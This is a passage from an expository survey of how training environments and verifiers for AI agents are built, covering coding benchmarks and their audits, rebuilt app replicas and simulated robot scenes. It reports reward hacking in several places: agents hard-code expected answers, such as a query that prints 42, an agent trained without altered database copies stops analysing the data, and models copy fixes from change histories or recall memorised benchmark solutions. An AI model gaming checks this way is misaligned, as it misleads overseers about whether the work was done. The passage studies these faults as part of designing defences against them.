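A builder could avoid installing the code altogether by comparing the agent's fix with the programmer's. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta did this in *SWE-RL* (2025). Their model receives the issue and the relevant code and writes a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. A patch in the wrong format earns −1. Any other patch earns a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the programmer's patch:

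similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the programmer's fix for the bill contains the condition `if i < extra`, where `i` is a person's position in the list, counting from 0, and `extra` is the number of leftover pennies. An agent writes `if i > extra` instead. Eleven of the 12 characters match, so the similarity is 22/24, or about 0.92. But the agent's code splits the £9 bill into [300, 301, 301], which is two pence too much. SWE-RL compares whole patches, where one wrong character would lower the score even less. A correct solution that hands out the leftover pennies in a loop, however, might share little text with the programmer's and score poorly.

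Because no code has to run during training, Wei and colleagues could draw on about 11 million pull requests. Textual similarity also gives partial credit, so the model can learn from tasks even if it would never pass their tests. Yang and colleagues call this kind of similarity superficial, but the resulting 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Jain and colleagues list that score as the result of using tests to help choose the best of 500 attempts, so it is not comparable with SWE-smith's 40.2%, which allowed one attempt per task. SWE-RL therefore still ran code to choose among the trained model's attempts.

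### What auditors found in the tests

Tests check the code's behaviour instead of its wording, but they can still depend on how the programmer happened to solve the problem. The issue about the £10 bill doesn't specify who should pay the extra penny. An agent whose code returns [333, 333, 334] has fixed the fault, but it fails the test because the programmer charged the extra penny to the first person.

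In 2026, OpenAI looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified. It had created this benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of the 500, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task.

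They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI's summary attributes all of these flaws to tests that reject correct solutions, but the fuller account also includes faulty descriptions.

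OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, which makes tasks with unfair tests more likely to be included than in a random sample. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest, but the audit gives no evidence that most of the benchmark is flawed.

One flawed task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagrams show the types declared for variables. The programmer who solved it wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error before any test of the diagrams runs. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three faults in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three faults, though the task's description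 covers only one.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model can therefore use a memorised answer to pass an unfair test that a solution based only on the description would fail.

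OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The reviewers checked only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults the filter had missed.

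The independent audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives a lower figure. It estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names the programmer chose. The definitions differ, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers selected weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

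The best model's score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorised solutions could explain part of this. The environment can also contain the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A builder who restores the old code therefore has to make sure the history doesn't include the later fix.

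OpenAI traces the problems to the material's original purpose. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues, often during a long discussion, and they write tests to check the specific change they are making. The reviewer of the bill-splitting fix can see who pays the extra penny, so they have no reason to object to a test that checks for that result. The test becomes unfair only when someone uses it to judge other people's solutions.

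An unfair test lowers the score in a benchmark, but in training it changes what the agent learns. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the extra penny to the last person and one gives it to the first, as the test requires. GRPO assigns the one that passes an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, although all eight fixed the fault. The agent learns to favour the programmer's habit. This is harmless for a penny, but across thousands of tasks, such tests reward guessing at unstated details.

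Training sets have had less human checking than these benchmarks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests are fair, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. For SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues built an agent that judges the quality of whole tasks, and its judgments matched human labels in 79% of cases. Both tools can remove some bad tasks but would leave many in place.

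### Rebuilding a workspace from a session log

All of these methods need a repository that stores the earlier code. Many recorded sessions have no repository, only a log of the commands someone ran and the files they opened. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt workspaces from such logs, but the logs came from AI agents working through a terminal (a window for text commands), not from human experts.

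An agent's log is unusually informative because the agent has to read a file's contents into the log before it can use them. Suppose an agent opened `billing.py`, changed two lines and created `report.py`. From the log, Wu and colleagues' program would restore `billing.py` as it was when the agent first opened it, and leave out the changed lines and `report.py` because they are part of the solution.

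This recovers only the files the agent touched, an average of 2.9 per workspace for ordinary terminal sessions. A second agent, instructed not to solve the task, then adds whatever else the task seems to need, such as data files and settings, which raises the average to 22.4 files. Finally, a language model judges whether the workspace contains enough to attempt the task. It accepted 40.2% of the terminal workspaces before the additions and 93.5% after. The researchers obtained 37,273 usable workspaces from about 360,000 logs.

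Most of the files in a finished workspace are therefore invented. In a manual check of 30 completed workspaces, none revealed the solution, but eight contained substantial material that the task did not need. The language model also judged whether the context was sufficient but not whether the software would build. It is therefore uncertain how closely these workspaces match the originals, although an agent can still practise useful skills in an invented project.

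To find out whether the rebuilding was worthwhile, Wu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 35,800 examples in two ways and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They averaged the scores over two agent programs.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Copying the original logs | 36.7% |
| Copying a stronger model's new solutions in the rebuilt workspaces | 52.1% |

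Training the model to copy the original logs made it worse, while training it on the new solutions helped. The rebuilt workspaces made those solutions possible, but a stronger model than the agents in the original logs produced them, so part of the gain must come from the better teacher. A cleaner comparison used the same teacher and one agent program. The model scored 48.7% when the workspaces contained only recovered files and 52.9% when they also contained the invented ones.

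The rebuilt workspaces can also hold new tasks, with new tests that an agent writes. Doubling the training data by adding workspaces raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task or solution in the same workspaces raised it to only about 54%. This is weak evidence because the results varied by several points between runs, but it fits Bosworth's remark about Meta's recordings that variety matters more than volume. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one model wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, so its tests may miss its own mistakes.

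Human sessions would probably be harder to rebuild. A programmer may read only one screenful of a long file, or work from memory without opening any file, and in either case the recording lacks the full contents.

### Checking answers on altered copies

Weak tests have a more promising remedy than strict ones. An agent could pass all three bill-splitting tests by adding a line that returns [334, 333, 333] whenever the total is 1000 and the number of people is three. This is reward hacking, and the obvious defence is to test the code on other bills. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates this defence for agents that analyse databases.

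Their tasks need neither an expert nor a written question. A program picks a random series of valid operations, such as filtering a table and counting the rows, and runs it on a database. The agent sees the database and the final result, and has to find a query that produces the same result, though it can use different operations.

Suppose the database holds the shop's orders, the hidden query counts the late ones, and the result is 42. The agent could earn the reward without analyzing the data by submitting a query that just prints 42. To prevent this, the researchers make altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. They delete 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows, along with any records that depend on the deleted rows. For tasks in Python, they also multiply columns of measurements by random factors. They then run both the hidden query and the agent's query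 on each copy.

| Query | Original | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden query: count the late orders | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| Agent prints 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Agent counts the refunds | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Agent counts orders delivered after the promised date | 42 | 31 | 28 |

All four queries give the same result on the original, so a reward based on it alone could not distinguish them. The printed answer fails to match on both copies. The query that counts refunds fails on the first copy and matches on the second by coincidence. The last query matches on both, so it earns the full reward even if its wording differs from the hidden query's.

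The formula for the reward is

R = (1 + 0.5 × (1 − t / t_max)) × min(m_1, …, m_K)

Here m_k is the agreement on copy k, from 0 to 1, and K is two for database queries and three for Python. Because the formula takes the minimum, a lucky match on one copy cannot make up for a failure on another. When a result has many rows, the agent earns partial credit for partial overlap. The first factor rewards speed, where t is the number of turns the agent used and t_max is the limit. An agent that fully matches both copies after four of 16 turns earns 1.375. If its agreement is 1 on one copy and 0.6 on the other after the same number of turns, it earns 0.825.

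The copies must differ enough to catch a solution that only prints the answer, so Liu and colleagues keep a task only if its hidden query gives a meaningful result on every copy and a different result on at least one. If the result were the same on every copy, printing it would still earn the full reward.

They also trained an agent without the copies. It stopped querying the database, and every query it submitted had the expected answer written into it. On 208 new tasks of the same kind, its accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 28.1% for the untrained model and 46.1% for the agent trained with the copies. Training with the copies also raised average accuracy on ordinary data-analysis tasks by more than nine percentage points across different amounts of later training.

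The method needs a trustworthy reference that can run on every copy. A random query meets this requirement automatically because the task is to reproduce what it does. In a coding environment, a programmer's fix could serve as the reference, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. A builder could run the agent's `split_bill` and the programmer's on hundreds of random bills and compare the results. This would catch the agent that had memorised the answer for £10.

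But on almost every bill that doesn't divide evenly, the comparison would also reject an agent that gives the extra penny to the last person. More copies make the check harder to cheat but no fairer. To accept both solutions, someone has to work out what the issue requires and test for that. Here, the shares should add up to the bill, and no two should differ by more than a penny.

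## Phone apps: rebuilding software from recorded use

Companies that run shopping and food-delivery apps keep much of their code and data on their own servers, so outsiders can't give an agent the original software to practise on, as they can with a programmer's repository. They can instead record the screens and taps as someone uses the app, then write new software that behaves the same way. In 2026, researchers did this for dozens of apps and trained agents in the copies. The agents got better at using the real apps, but how much they improved depended on how the researchers had checked the copies.

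### Why live apps are poor places to practise

An agent that practises ordering lunch a thousand times on a live app may place a thousand real orders. A live app is also hard to reset, because prices and stock change, advertisements pop up, and the cart may still hold items from the last attempt. The training program can't check the order record, because it is on the company's server. Builders therefore often use a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to judge success from screenshots.

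Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, measured the time and money needed to train agents on live mini-apps, which run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. One action took 4.81 seconds on a live mini-app and 0.42 seconds on a rebuilt copy. A full attempt took about 13.6 minutes live and 6.1 minutes on the copy. The speedup is smaller for a full attempt because the agent also needs time to compute its actions. Renting a phone in the cloud costs $0.17 a minute, or about $2.30 per live attempt. At that rate, 12 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks cost about $28,000, including only $60 for judging the screenshots.

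### One small app for each task

Current models cannot reliably write a whole commercial app, so GUI-GENESIS builds a separate web app for each task, with only the pages and data that the task needs. For "order a beef burger without onions", it would work as follows:

1. An existing agent attempts the task in the live app while software stores the screenshots and the agent's actions.
2. A coding model that can read images receives the task and the screenshots, and writes a specification for a phone-sized web app.
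3. The model lists the files it needs and writes them one by one, with invented data. Any list of choices has to include at least three plausible wrong ones, so that the agent can't succeed by tapping the only burger on the menu.
4. In the server program, the model includes a function that calculates the reward from the app's stored data.
5. The model reviews its own code and writes a test script. The script performs the ideal sequence of taps and checks that the app responds and the reward arrives. If a check fails, the model tries again, up to five times in total.

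The recordings in step 1 come from a baseline agent rather than an expert, and Cao and colleagues used them whether or not the agent had succeeded. A failed attempt still shows the app's colours, buttons and some of its pages, but not what happens on pages the agent never reached. In their instructions, they warned the coding model that the recording might be wrong and told it to use the screenshots mainly as a guide to style. Much of the copy's behaviour must therefore come from what the model had already learned about ordering food.

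About 83% of the apps passed their self-tests within five tries. The researchers write in their description of the method that only these apps enter the training set. In their results, however, they explain that they also kept the last version of the apps that failed, so that the tasks would match those in the live training runs. About one training app in six may therefore have had a broken page or an unreachable reward. The 1,118 apps for training and testing cost $302, or about 27 cents each.

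### Rewards read from the app's data

For the burger task, the researchers give this reward function as an illustration:

r = α × [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) × [the cart contains no onions]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, and α sets how much each condition counts. With α at 0.5, four possible carts earn the following rewards.

| Cart at the end | Burger | No onions | Reward |
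|---|---|---|---|
| Beef burger without onions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Beef burger with onions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fruit salad | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The function needs no screenshots and always returns the same score for the same cart. However, an empty cart earns as much as a burger with onions. If seven of eight attempts end with an empty cart and one with an onion burger, every advantage under GRPO is zero, and the agent gets no credit for finding the burger. Checking for onions only when the cart contains a burger would fix this. The coding model was instructed not to give any reward for merely opening the app, so the functions it wrote may have avoided this fault.

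One reward function in the paper has a different weakness. The task is to check tomorrow's weather in Lvliang, and the specification gives 0.3 for entering the city's name, 0.6 for opening its page and 1.0 for reaching tomorrow's forecast. The finished code gives 1.0 as soon as the agent opens the city's page, because that page in the copied app already shows tomorrow's weather. An agent trained there would never practise choosing a date, which a real weather app may require.

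Cao and colleagues trained agents on 969 tasks and tested them on 149 others in live mini-apps, and people judged the results. All the agents started from the same vision-language model, which had already learned to copy recorded actions.

| Further training | Source of the reward | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.91% | 55 |
| In live apps | Model judging screenshots | 40.94% | 61 |
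| In rebuilt apps | Model judging screenshots | 41.61% | 62 |
| In rebuilt apps | Function reading the app's data | 42.28% | 63 |

The researchers describe the last result as surpassing live training by 3.27% in relative terms, but the difference is only two tasks and could easily be chance. The stronger finding is that training in cheap copies worked about as well as training in the real apps, although both improved on the starting model by only six to eight tasks.

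The model that judged screenshots also accepted too many attempts. On rebuilt versions of the 149 test tasks, it accepted 71.81% of the best agent's attempts, while the reward functions gave a full score to 48.99%. In one ride-booking task, the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong intermediate stops.

### Checking what the last screen doesn't show

A builder who can't read a program's data can have a verifier operate the program after the agent has finished. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a verifier. A model called the judge turns the task into a list of checks, then uses the agent's recorded actions and most recent screenshots to mark each check satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any check is unresolved and none is violated, a second model, the probe, opens menus and files in the live program to look for evidence. The judge then decides again, with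 at most two rounds of probing.

One task was to turn off the presenter console in a presentation program. The setting is in an options menu that none of the agent's screenshots showed. The trained judge's instructions to the probe named the menu to open, and the probe found the setting in two steps. An untrained judge's instructions were only to check whether the console was off, and the probe took nine steps without finding the answer.

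The judge has to learn when probing is worthwhile. In training, skipping the probe increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. GRPO doesn't suit this training because the judge can't make several attempts from the same state. Each agent leaves the program in a state that a second run may not reproduce, such as a document with unsaved changes, and the probe's clicks change it further. The VeriCUA researchers therefore compare each verdict's reward with the average over a batch of different attempts.

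On desktop tasks, the trained judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's test programs 74.09% of the time without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing. The match rate was 77.50% on phone tasks it had not trained on, and only 62.75% on web tasks. When the researchers used the judge's verdicts as the reward for another agent, that agent solved 132 of 280 desktop tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 123. Using the same verifier with an untrained judge raised the number to 128.

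Probing therefore helps, but a verifier that is wrong nearly one time in five is a poor substitute for a test that reads the program's state. The desktop tests used to train and grade this judge also read the program's state. Such tests are easy to write for a rebuilt app because the builder controls all of its data.

### The right result by the wrong route

Besides letting a verifier read the final state correctly, the copy must reach that state the way the real app does. In Meituan, a Chinese app for food delivery and other local services, a user who taps "Disable quick pay" gets a confirmation screen, and the setting stays on until the user confirms. In one rebuilt version, the first tap turned quick pay off immediately. A verifier that checks only the final setting would accept this version, and an agent trained in it would learn to stop after one tap, which would leave quick pay on in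 the real app.

In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this error in a copy they built using the method from *PhoneWorld* (2026). In 14.3% of the tasks they tested in such copies, the final values were right even though at least one action had the wrong effect.

They blame the order of work. By their account, PhoneWorld gives a coding agent the most common types of screen, the observed transitions between screens, and page descriptions written from two or three screenshots each. People then compare some typical sequences in the copy with the original. *CUA-Gym*, also from 2026, starts from a topic description instead of recordings. A planning agent writes a specification, and other agents build the software and its verifiers. In both cases, the coding agent decides what each button does while writing the code. If the recordings are ambiguous, its guess becomes the app's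 behaviour, and tests based on the same guess will pass even if it is wrong.

### Settling what the app does before writing code

Wang and colleagues collected recordings from people who consented to record themselves using 50 Chinese apps on their own accounts. They accepted only the 6,541 recordings that showed the task had succeeded, then selected 1,570 of them. To keep the selection varied, their software grouped the recordings by the meaning of the instruction, drew from every group and avoided recordings that began with the same actions. They selected 50 recordings for each app with several lines of business, such as Meituan, and 20 for each simpler app.

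A language model then combines all the recordings of an app into one description of how the app works, which the researchers call the app model. For example, one recording starts on a home page for Xi'an and another on a home page for Beijing. These could be two pages, or one page with a setting for the city. The app model treats them as one page, and each practice task sets the city when it starts. Every supported action becomes a rule of this form:

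(page, button, action, condition) → (data read, data changed, next page, visible result)

Each rule also links to the moments in the recordings that support it. Suppose tapping "Pay" opens a password screen in one recording and completes the payment in another. If the recordings show that quick pay was off in the first case and on in the second, the model adds that condition and keeps both results. If nothing in the recordings explains the difference, the conflict stays unresolved and the copy supports neither result. The method doesn't choose the more common result, because most of the recordings could share the same settings.

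A series of model calls then turns the app model into a working web app. One component holds the data and applies the rules, while the pages only display the data and pass taps to it. Buttons without a supported rule appear on the screen but do nothing. Building and checking one app takes an estimated 3.6 hours and 1,160 model calls.

### Replaying the recordings

To check a copy, the system tries to repeat every recorded task in it:

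1. It resets the copy to the situation in which the recording began.
2. It carries out the task through the copy's screens and stops if something blocks it.
3. A reviewing model compares the result with the original recording. It looks at the information on the screens, the effects of actions along the way and the final state, but does not see the app model or the copy's own tests.
4. If they differ, the reviewer reports the step, what should have happened and what did. A repair agent can then edit the copy's code but not the app model.
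5. The system repeats every task that the edit could have affected, starting from the beginning.

The reviewer accepts a different route if that route preserves the decisions and effects that matter, whereas some programmers' tests accept only one solution. In the quick pay example, the reviewer would detect the missing confirmation screen in step 3. Of the 1,570 recorded tasks, 1,171 passed the first time, and the rest passed after at most three rounds of repair. Restarting from the beginning was necessary because 233 of 1,884 edits broke something that had worked before.

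The researchers also test situations that no recording contains. For example, an attempt with no actions must earn no reward, which would catch the empty-cart fault in the burger formula. An order for the wrong item must fail, and repeating an action must not earn credit twice.

Freezing the app model prevents an agent from changing it during a repair to force the copy to match a recording. The system would drop any task that could pass only with a different app model, until someone returned to the recordings and built a new one.

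### How closely the copies matched

Wang and colleagues compared several building methods on 200 recorded tasks from ten apps. For each task, another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared an attempt in the copy with the original recording and made six yes-or-no checks: whether the attempt reached the end, whether the pages showed what they should, and whether the starting and changing state, the effects of actions, the final outcome and the data were right. The researchers call the share of tasks that pass all six checks workflow fidelity.

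| Building method | Reached the end | Passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym's method, without recordings | 34.4% | 8.2% |
| CUA-Gym's method, with recordings | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| PhoneWorld's method | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| GUI-GENESIS's method | 94.8% | 59.8% |
| Trace2World, checked by its own tests | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| Trace2World, checked by replay | 98.0% | 91.1% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the system checked the copies with its own tests or against recordings. The system derived its tests from the same app model as the code, so both could contain the same misunderstanding. Copies checked with these tests let the agent reach the end of almost every task but more often did something wrong along the way. When the researchers applied each kind of check to new attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 22 of the 160 that the system's own tests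 had accepted, but only one of the 176 accepted by comparison with recordings.

The comparison with rival methods needs more caution, since the Trace2World team built all the rival versions itself. PhoneWorld's public code did not include its building agent, so the team worked from the paper's description and replaced PhoneWorld's human checkers with a model. CUA-Gym was not designed to reproduce a particular app. GUI-GENESIS had the advantage of successful human recordings in this comparison, but it builds a separate app for each task, so its design doesn't require data to stay consistent from one task to the next. All the methods had a limit of six hours per app, and unfinished copies counted as failures. But the rivals used a stronger model for building than Trace2World did, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain Trace2World's lead.

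Using a model as the reviewer seems to matter less. People relabelled 1,200 of its verdicts and agreed with 90.2% of them, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other. Every method scored one to four percentage points higher with the human labels, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

A more important limit is that the builders had used the same 200 recordings to make the copies, so the test measures how well a copy reproduces behaviour its builder has seen. Even here, 20 of the 200 tasks failed in Trace2World's copies. All of them had passed replay during construction, so passing once evidently did not guarantee passing again.

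### From the copies to real phones

To find out whether fidelity matters for training, Wang and colleagues trained one set of agents in copies checked by replay and another in copies that had passed only their own tests. They tested both sets on the same 100 tasks, in the copies and on real phones. Half the tasks were new sequences of steps, and the other half used familiar sequences with different items or settings. The figures are averages over three training runs.

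| Check on the training apps | Gain in the copies | Gain on real phones | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own tests | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |
| Replay of the recordings | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |

On real phones, agents trained in the less faithful apps gained six percentage points less than those trained in the more faithful ones, although they gained slightly more in the copies. They succeeded in the copy but failed on the phone on 18.3% of the tasks, compared with 10.0% for the other agents. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on rebuilding anyone else's method.

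The phone test excluded irreversible actions and used only starting states that the researchers could restore. This was sensible, but it left out steps such as final payments, where a missing confirmation screen would do the most harm.

### Making tasks the agent can learn from

Recordings from 40 of the apps supplied 1,280 practice tasks. Once an agent has mastered most of these tasks, it learns little from them, and the researchers' variant of GRPO drops any group in which every attempt succeeds.

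Trace2World can create more tasks without new recordings because each finished app comes with an index of its pages, items and supported actions. If a recording shows someone ordering a snow-top coffee, a new task can be to order a latte using the same buttons and rules. Harder tasks combine actions from several recordings or require the agent to return to information it saw earlier. Before training, the system rejects any request that needs an unsupported action.

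A stronger model first has to show that each remaining candidate task is possible. The learning agent then attempts the task four times. If its average reward is above 0.8, the system tries to make the task harder, and drops the task if it can't. The system also uses the agent's weaknesses to decide which tasks to propose next. About three-quarters of the tasks made this way gave rewards that varied usefully between attempts, compared with fewer than half when the same generator had no information about the agent.

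The agent receives a reward of 1 if the task's final condition holds when the attempt ends. Otherwise it receives the fraction of the task's checkpoints that hold at that moment. Suppose a task has four checkpoints, one for adding the right drink, one for choosing the right shop, and two for placing the order. An agent that adds the drink and chooses the shop but never places the order receives 0.5. If it removes the drink before stopping, it receives 0.25, because the checks apply only to the final state.

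On a benchmark of 1,044 tasks in the copies, the starting model had a success rate of 40.9%, and the agent trained on recorded tasks had 48.7%. Further training with the guided tasks raised this to 61.1%. With the same amount of further training, the agent reached 56.9% using tasks made without feedback, 55.3% using recorded tasks with only the items changed, and 52.2% using the original tasks. Feedback from the agent therefore accounts for about four points of the improvement.

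The extra tasks helped much less on the 100-task phone test, raising the gain over the starting model only from 15.7 to 16.3 points. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. It may have been small because 80 of the 100 tasks resembled the original recordings, which left few harder tasks on which to measure progress. On AndroidDaily, a separate benchmark that uses live apps, success rose from 51.9% after the recorded tasks to 58.3% after the guided ones. The extra tasks therefore seem to help outside the copied apps, though by an uncertain amount.

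### Actions nobody recorded

An agent in training will tap buttons that no demonstrator touched. Trace2World responds that the button is not interactive and leaves the app unchanged, which avoids teaching the agent false behaviour. Buttons unrelated to the current task also do nothing, whether or not a demonstrator used them. On a real phone, a wrong button would often open another page, and the agent would have to find its way back. The agent therefore gets less practice at recovering from mistakes, and the message helps it rule out wrong buttons.

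In the refund example, a copy built this way would do nothing when the agent submitted £400, because no clerk had typed that amount. More recordings reduce such gaps. When the researchers increased the recordings of ten apps from 100 to 290, the number of supported routes rose from 270 to 512, while fidelity fell only from 92.6% to 91.1%. But some gaps will remain no matter how many successful recordings a builder collects.

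A language model could fill these gaps by predicting how the app would respond. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in place of the whole environment, without writing any replica software. Its system, Trace2Env, turns recordings into a reference file called a worldbook, which contains the possible actions, the facts to track, examples from the recordings and general rules inferred from them. When an agent acts, the model uses the worldbook to propose a response and any lasting changes. A separate program checks the changes against the rules and stores them for later turns.

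The stored changes matter when an action has no visible result. If an agent deletes `report.txt`, the screen may not change, but opening the file ten steps later should produce an error. A model that works only from the conversation so far can fail to account for the deletion and generate made-up contents for the file.

To test consistency, Long and colleagues had an agent complete tasks while a language model simulated the environment. They then repeated the same actions in the real environments, the text simulations ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

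| Environment | How the model played it | Success in the imitation | Success when repeated for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | From a prompt alone | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld | From a prompt alone | 92.5% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

In the real environments, the agent succeeded on 93% of the ALFWorld tasks and 85% of the ScienceWorld tasks. The prompted model made the tasks look easier than they were. In one case, the agent tried to place a tissue box with "put", a command ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted model returned a success message, and its later responses stayed consistent with this error until the agent appeared to have finished the task. Trace2Env's response correctly showed that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the supported command, "move".

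The evidence is weaker for phone apps. On a benchmark of single Android steps, where the model predicts a text list of what the next screen contains, Trace2Env scored 65.10 out of 100 with one language model and 65.50 with another. Showing each model five similar moments from the recordings instead gave scores of 66.50 and 60.78, respectively. Also, many of the recordings in these experiments came from AI agents rather than people.

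Long and colleagues have not yet trained an agent in Trace2Env. Training would be a harder test than a single attempt at each task, because if the model once accepted an impossible command and the task then appeared complete, the agent would become more likely to use that command again.

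## Robot manipulation: building a simulated scene from one demonstration

When a robot learns to stack cups on a real table, someone has to put the cups back after every attempt. A simulated scene avoids this, but it needs the right shapes, distances and contact between surfaces. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt such scenes in a simulator, each from a single successful demonstration on a real robot. An AI agent then practised in the simulator by writing and revising the robot's control program.

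The recording contains colour images, the distance from the camera to each visible point, the robot's joint angles and its gripper commands. The recording's first frame shows the scene, and its final state defines success. The movements in between worked on the real robot, so they should also work in an accurate simulation of the scene. The agent isn't meant to imitate them, as it does the motion-capture clips in *DeepMimic*.

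### Rebuilding the scene and checking it

The rebuilding takes five steps:

1. Software works out the camera's position by matching the robot's known shape to the images.
2. An image model outlines the task's objects in the first frame.
3. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, makes a 3D model of each object, including hollows and moving parts such as drawers.
4. The system fits these models to the measured distances, adds the table and the robot, and loads everything into a physics simulator. Mass and friction get standard values.
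5. It turns the final state into a list of geometric relations, such as "the apple is inside the bowl", and requires that the robot has let go and the objects have stopped moving.

Before practice starts, the system checks the scene by having the simulated robot repeat the recorded joint and gripper commands without adjusting to what happens. Objects move only if something touches them. When the researchers made the table 2 cm too low, or the objects 20% too large, the gripper came up without the apple.

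The second check compares each object's outline in the simulated image with its outline in the recording. The score is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. If the copy of an apple is 20% too large in diameter but correctly centred, its outline covers 1.44 times the correct area, so the score is 1/1.44, or about 0.69.

The system compares several reconstructions of the same scene and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. It could therefore miss an error that all the reconstructions share. Once a scene has passed, a person confirms the success criterion, which the control program can neither read nor change.

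### Practising by rewriting a program

The program consists of steps such as grasping or placing an object, each with its own checks and a limited number of retries. It uses only information that the real robot would have, plus the points where the gripper touched the objects in the demonstration. In each round, Claude Opus 5.5 runs the program on 20 practice layouts, finds the earliest step that went wrong and revises the code. Claude keeps the revision only if the program succeeds more often on 20 other layouts. In one task, the first program held the apple beside the bowl. Claude got the apple into the bowl by replacing a single arm movement with a loop through lower and lower heights.

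Sun and colleagues tested each of eight tabletop tasks on 50 new layouts, with every object shifted a few centimetres and rotated. The table shows the average for all eight tasks and the results for the four hardest: passing a mug between two arms and placing it, opening a drawer and putting something inside, sweeping with a brush, and lifting a carton onto a box.

| Method | All eight | Mug | Drawer | Sweep | Carton |
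|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the demonstration | 8% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Agent's first program, average of three | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, a pretrained robot model | 31% | 72% | 4% | 32% | 52% |
| Diffusion Policy, a network trained from scratch | 50% | 94% | 26% | 70% | 88% |
| Agent's program after practice | 97% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 94% |

The comparison with the first program is the most informative because the agents were of the same kind, had the same tools, and differed only in whether they could practise. The two neural networks learned each task by copying 100 successful runs of the finished program. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is little data for a model as large as π0.5, and they used default settings for both networks.

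The agent also needed to know where an attempt had failed. When it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, it reached 12% on the mug task and 0% on the drawer after eight rounds. When it accepted revisions without the test on other layouts, it still solved the mug task but stayed at 0% on the drawer.

### From the simulator to four robots

Those tests all used the scenes where the agent had practised, so the trials on real robots are better evidence. The robot used for the demonstrations succeeded in 73 of 80 trials. The agent also practised separately for each of three other robots, using the same scenes and criteria but no demonstrations from those robots.

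| Robot | Simulated success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, used for the demonstrations | 97% | 73 of 80 |
| Franka, two arms | 96% | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms on a lift | 80% | 61 of 80 |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid with five-finger hands | 77% | 13 of 40 |

Overall, 223 of 280 real trials (80%) succeeded. The G1 did badly because its body shifts whenever its arms move, and the simulation left this out. The first robot's finished programs solved none of the tasks on the LIFT2 without further practice, but the demonstration was still useful for building an environment for the LIFT2 to practice in.

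Sun and colleagues also recreated the layout of each real trial in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is more persuasive, because the xTrainer succeeds so often that unrelated outcomes would match about 89% of the time, compared with about 65% for the LIFT2.

### What a faulty scene does to practice

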